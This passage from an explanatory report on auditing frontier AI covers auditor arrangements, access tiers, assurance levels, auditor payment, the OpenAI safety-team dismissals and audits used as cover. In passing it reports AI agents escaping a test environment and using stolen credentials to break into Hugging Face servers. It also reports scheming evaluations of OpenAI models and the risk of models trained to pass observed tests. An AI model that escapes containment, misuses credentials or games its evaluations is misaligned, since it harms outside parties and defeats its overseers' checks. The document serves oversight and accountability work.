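- the fixes the team considered, including those it rejected and why
- the side effects it predicted, and whether they occurred
- every retest, including the failures
- the remaining risk, in numbers where possible
- who accepted or refused it, when, and who disagreed
- the date or event that reopens the decision

The team should keep this record even if it cancels the project. If another group at the hospital later proposes a sepsis alarm that uses the same two vital signs, it could use the record to avoid repeating the experiment on the ward.

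## Choosing auditors and giving them access

The auditor who opens the sealed records for the final test could be one of the developers' colleagues, an employee who reports to the board, a consultant or a civil servant. Auditors closer to a project can see more of it but usually find it harder to criticise. Good rules on access and payment can help an auditor see the project well and criticise it freely.

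### Five arrangements compared

An internal audit department belongs to the company but reports to the board, so a product manager can't weaken its findings. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff such a department: with employees, with an outside provider, or with a permanent head who brings in specialists for particular audits. Their comparison also includes government bodies and reviewers within the development team.

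| Who audits | Access | Expertise | Speed | Conflicts of interest | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in the development team | Everything, immediately | They know the system well but may know little about auditing | Hours or days | Severe, because they judge their own or their friends' work and share the deadline | Daily checks of code and data |
| Internal audit department | Wide, within the company's own security | It knows the company but may lack either AI specialists or experienced auditors | Slow to set up, then quick to redirect | Moderate, because the company pays their salaries | Gates, governance and following up fixes |
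| Mixed team | Wide for employees, narrower for outsiders | The broadest | Takes coordination, but can add specialists at short notice | Lower, if the outsiders can report disagreement | Serious hazards before release |
| Outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on audit methods, weaker on the company's own systems | Quick to start, then weeks or months | It wants the next contract | Claims that customers or the public rely on |
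| Government body | Depends on the law or the company's consent | Can include secret information about weapons and attackers | Varies with staff and priorities | No fee from the company, but possible political pressure | National-security risks |

Gomez and colleagues think the mixed team offers frontier developers the best balance. The head of audit can read the most sensitive files and pass on only what the specialists need. But an employee and a consultant may each assume the other is following up a finding, so somebody has to assign every finding to one person. A young company can start with an outside provider while it recruits. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

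Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. This is compatible with Gomez and colleagues' advice because a board, unlike a customer, can question its internal auditor and dismiss a manager who ignores the findings. A customer therefore has more reason to want an outsider's report.

Government bodies can be among the better-staffed evaluators. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff, compared with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, both nonprofit evaluators. But companies have mostly given government testers access voluntarily. The July 2026 incident also showed that a public body's test, too, can endanger outsiders.

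A mixed team would suit the sepsis system. The data scientists can check one another's code every day. The hospital's internal auditor can keep the sealed test set and the log of attempts, while a statistician and a neonatologist from another hospital judge the results. The neonatologist who reviewed the list of variables before training should not also audit that review.

### What the auditor needs to see

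Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might need into four kinds. The more sensitive kinds usually allow stronger conclusions.

| Kind of information | Examples | What it helps the auditor judge | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who is supposed to decide what | An ordinary company login |
| Procedural | Instructions, system documents, test methods | Whether a safeguard is well designed | The same login, with a confidentiality agreement and limits on handling documents |
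| Operational | Interviews, incident records, demonstrations by staff | Whether people follow the procedures | Controlled access, with supervised reading of messages |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results, code | Whether the model and software behave as the company claims | A secure environment, for a limited time |

An auditor can do useful work without the most sensitive material if the question is narrow enough. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss-120b model, METR reviewed the company's method for testing whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous. METR worked only from documents, which let it assess the method and recommend improvements but not confirm OpenAI's results.

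Developers can also give auditors deep access for a short time. Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models would scheme, meaning secretly pursue aims of their own. OpenAI let Apollo read the models' normally hidden reasoning for a fixed period and limited how much it could request. These limits made large-scale copying difficult but still let Apollo look for signs of scheming.

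Gomez and colleagues propose two tiers of auditors. Generalists read policies, personnel records and accounts on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators examine weights, red-team logs and security incidents in a "clean room", a computing environment with no outside network, where the company disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture to prevent data from being exported. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, evaluators must work in a guarded room at the company's headquarters.

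Gomez and colleagues want the clean room to log everything the evaluators do so that the company can detect theft, but these logs could also reveal the tests to the company. Brundage and colleagues want test environments to stop the company from observing the tests, because otherwise developers could train the model to pass them. One solution is to give the logs to security staff who are not allowed to share them with the developers, or to a third party that opens them only if someone suspects a leak.

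The sepsis project needs to divide access differently. The model's few weights are harmless, so everyone on the audit team can see them. The infants' medical records are sensitive, and only the statistician and the visiting neonatologist need them, preferably with the names removed.

If a company refuses access, the auditor can usually still reach a conclusion, but a weaker one. Professional standards distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires sufficient evidence, from "limited assurance", which an auditor can give after fewer checks. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without a good reason. While evidence is missing, for this or any other reason, the system cannot pass the gate.

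### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure confidence in an audit's conclusion rather than safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong | When feasible |
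|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | One system shows no glaring problem, if the company's statements are true | Staff may not follow the documents, and the company may be hiding something | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | The company ran its tests and followed its rules in the areas examined | Problems outside those areas, secret training runs, skilful fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
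| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | The conclusion very probably holds for the whole company | Somebody may have compromised the monitoring, or several parties may be colluding | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

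They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-4 would involve surprise inspections, checks built into the computing hardware and several audit teams working separately. It is meant for situations in which the parties would not trust each other's claims, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

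The earlier criterion for the White House Accord requires that the network log for a quarter's test runs show no connection to a system outside the approved list. At AAL-1, one of the company's engineers searches the log and gives the auditor the result, a sample of the log and a signed statement that the log is complete. The auditor can then write, "The company reported no unapproved connections, and we found none in the sample it gave us."

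At AAL-2, the auditor searches the whole log and tests whether it works. Suppose the auditor makes 59 unapproved connections from a test machine to their own server, without telling the engineers when, and all 59 appear in the log. The auditor can then conclude, "We found no other unapproved connections in the log, which recorded all 59 that we made." A log that missed 5% of such connections would have about a one-in-20 chance of passing this test.

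The AAL-2 conclusion is much stronger, but it still depends on the company's list of test machines. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts had the same weakness. It missed the fourth incident, and an auditor who relied on Anthropic's selection of transcripts would have missed it too. At AAL-3, the auditor could compare the list with records of all the company's computing power and ask what any unexplained machines were doing.

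### Who pays the auditor

A company usually pays its own outside auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can turn audits into rubber stamps, as happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Fixing the fee in advance does not solve the problem, because the auditor may still want next year's contract. An AI evaluator may also need the company's permission to test its next model, so even an evaluator that charges nothing has a reason to be lenient.

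The easiest remedy for a conflict of interest is for the auditor to disclose who paid for the audit, what other business it has with the company and whether the company could block publication. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, but it helps readers decide how much to trust the report.

Waiting periods prevent auditors from examining a company they have just left, or joining one they have just examined. They are hard to apply in a field with perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could do a narrow technical task on the audit but not lead it. Lead auditors should also own no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs.

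Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. AI auditors would find this limit hard to meet. Even a firm that audited all six companies that signed the Accord, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need other customers, or regulators would have to set a higher limit.

Accreditation would let a professional body check auditors' competence and withdraw their credentials after bad work. Brundage and colleagues also want an organisation that inspects the auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new organisation's inspectors could give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether the second auditor reaches the same conclusion.

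The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. An insurer could do so, since it loses money if the auditor underestimates a risk, though it may care little about harms its policy excludes. Or a regulator could collect a levy from the industry and hire the auditors. An AAL-2 audit priced at $1 million would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue only 0.2% of that revenue.

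The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

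This is encouraging, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also much easier than repeating an audit of a language model.

The evidence for the other remedies is thinner. Brundage and colleagues cite finance research showing that audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings. They say that publishing the terms of an audit may help, and they give no figures for waiting periods. Inspection uncovers bad audits, but two decades of inspections haven't solved the problem. In 2023 the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed, though the overall share is probably lower because it chooses many of those audits for looking risky.

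Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but Stan reports that the companies that signed the Accord are to hire their own auditors.

### Who counts as an auditor under the Accord

Desai objects that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer that hires the consultants who designed its safeguards and asks them a narrow question could apparently meet the same commitment as one that gives experienced evaluators months of access. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of audit quality.

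*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, also calls for rules. It argues that a credible market would protect the public and protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them with poor work. Desai and the commentator both make their living from audits, so they could profit from rules that keep competitors out. Brundage and colleagues have a similar interest, since some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI.

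Critics who don't sell audits have noticed related gaps. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, points out that the pact names no auditors. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the pact as a continuation of self-regulation. The objection about qualifications therefore deserves an answer, even if the particular rules that audit firms propose call for scepticism.

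A binding law can have the same gap. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, but Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. This is a slight exaggeration, because specialists already evaluate frontier models and accountants and security firms audit companies, but few people can do both. Desai acknowledges that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

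Setting requirements for the audit team would make more sense than setting them for each member. A team auditing a frontier model might need one person who has tested such models, one who has led audits, and a specialist in each serious hazard, such as biological weapons. The lead auditor would sign the report and take responsibility for the others' work. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without accreditation contribute in limited roles, so that the rules do not shrink an already small profession.

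### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside auditors rely on employees to explain documents and find logs. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents were seeking information for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

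About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It has not published the details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

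The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

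In a joint letter, the three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model and deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

The published facts do not settle who is right. An employee can mishandle confidential material while helping an auditor, and a company can use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for helping too much. The dismissals came after METR's report was out, but whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the next employee who deals with an outside evaluator may well answer fewer questions.

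A company can reduce this risk by agreeing with the auditor, before the audit begins, on a written list of what its contact person may share without asking, and by logging everything that person shares. Such a list and log would at least have let OpenAI and Korbak check the messages sent to METR against an agreed rule. The auditor should also have at least two contacts and a way to contact the board directly. If the company wants to dismiss a contact during the audit or in the following year, a board committee should review the reasons first, and the auditor should be told.

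### When an audit serves as cover

A company can hire an auditor, ask a narrow question, get a favourable answer and advertise that its product has passed an independent audit. Customers may then trust the product more, even if the audit didn't cover the most serious hazard. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, an employer whose tool heavily favours men can truthfully say that the tool has had the required audit.

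Brundage and colleagues call the underlying mistake an "abstraction error", which means treating a conclusion about one part as if it covered the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the company's best-behaved model, while employees use a riskier one internally.
- The model stays the same, but the company later relaxes a filter or connects a new tool.
- Each component is safe alone, but together they let an agent do something dangerous.
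- The public product is secure, but thieves can steal the weights from a poorly protected server and run the model without its safeguards.

The reply is that companies would advertise their products as safe even without an audit, with only their own word as evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that even an AAL-1 audit provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. Their argument is convincing when the audit report makes its limits obvious, but much less so when the company publishes only a favourable sentence, because a reader can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Neither Desai nor Brundage and colleagues provide evidence of how often readers are misled.

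A clean report is particularly hard to interpret, since companies can often fix problems before publication. The auditor may have found nothing, or may have found 20 faults that the company then repaired. The report should list the faults the company fixed during the audit, with enough detail to show how serious they were.

A reader can look for several other signs:

- The report names the exact version and settings, and explains what the auditor left out and why.
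- Someone other than the developers approved the pass marks before the tests.
- The auditor states which conclusions rest on the company's word and which requests for access it refused.
- The company could correct factual errors but could not change the conclusions or block publication.
- If the company published only a summary, the auditor has confirmed that it is fair.
- The report states which changes would cancel its findings.

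If the hospital announced only that its sepsis alarm "has passed an independent audit", parents could learn little from it. A more honest announcement would be: "In old records, version 1.4 gave an early warning in 66 of 100 cases of sepsis, and about one alarm in five was right. Auditors from another hospital checked these figures. Nobody has yet tested the alarm with doctors responding to it, and there were too few infants born before 26 weeks to judge how well it works for them."
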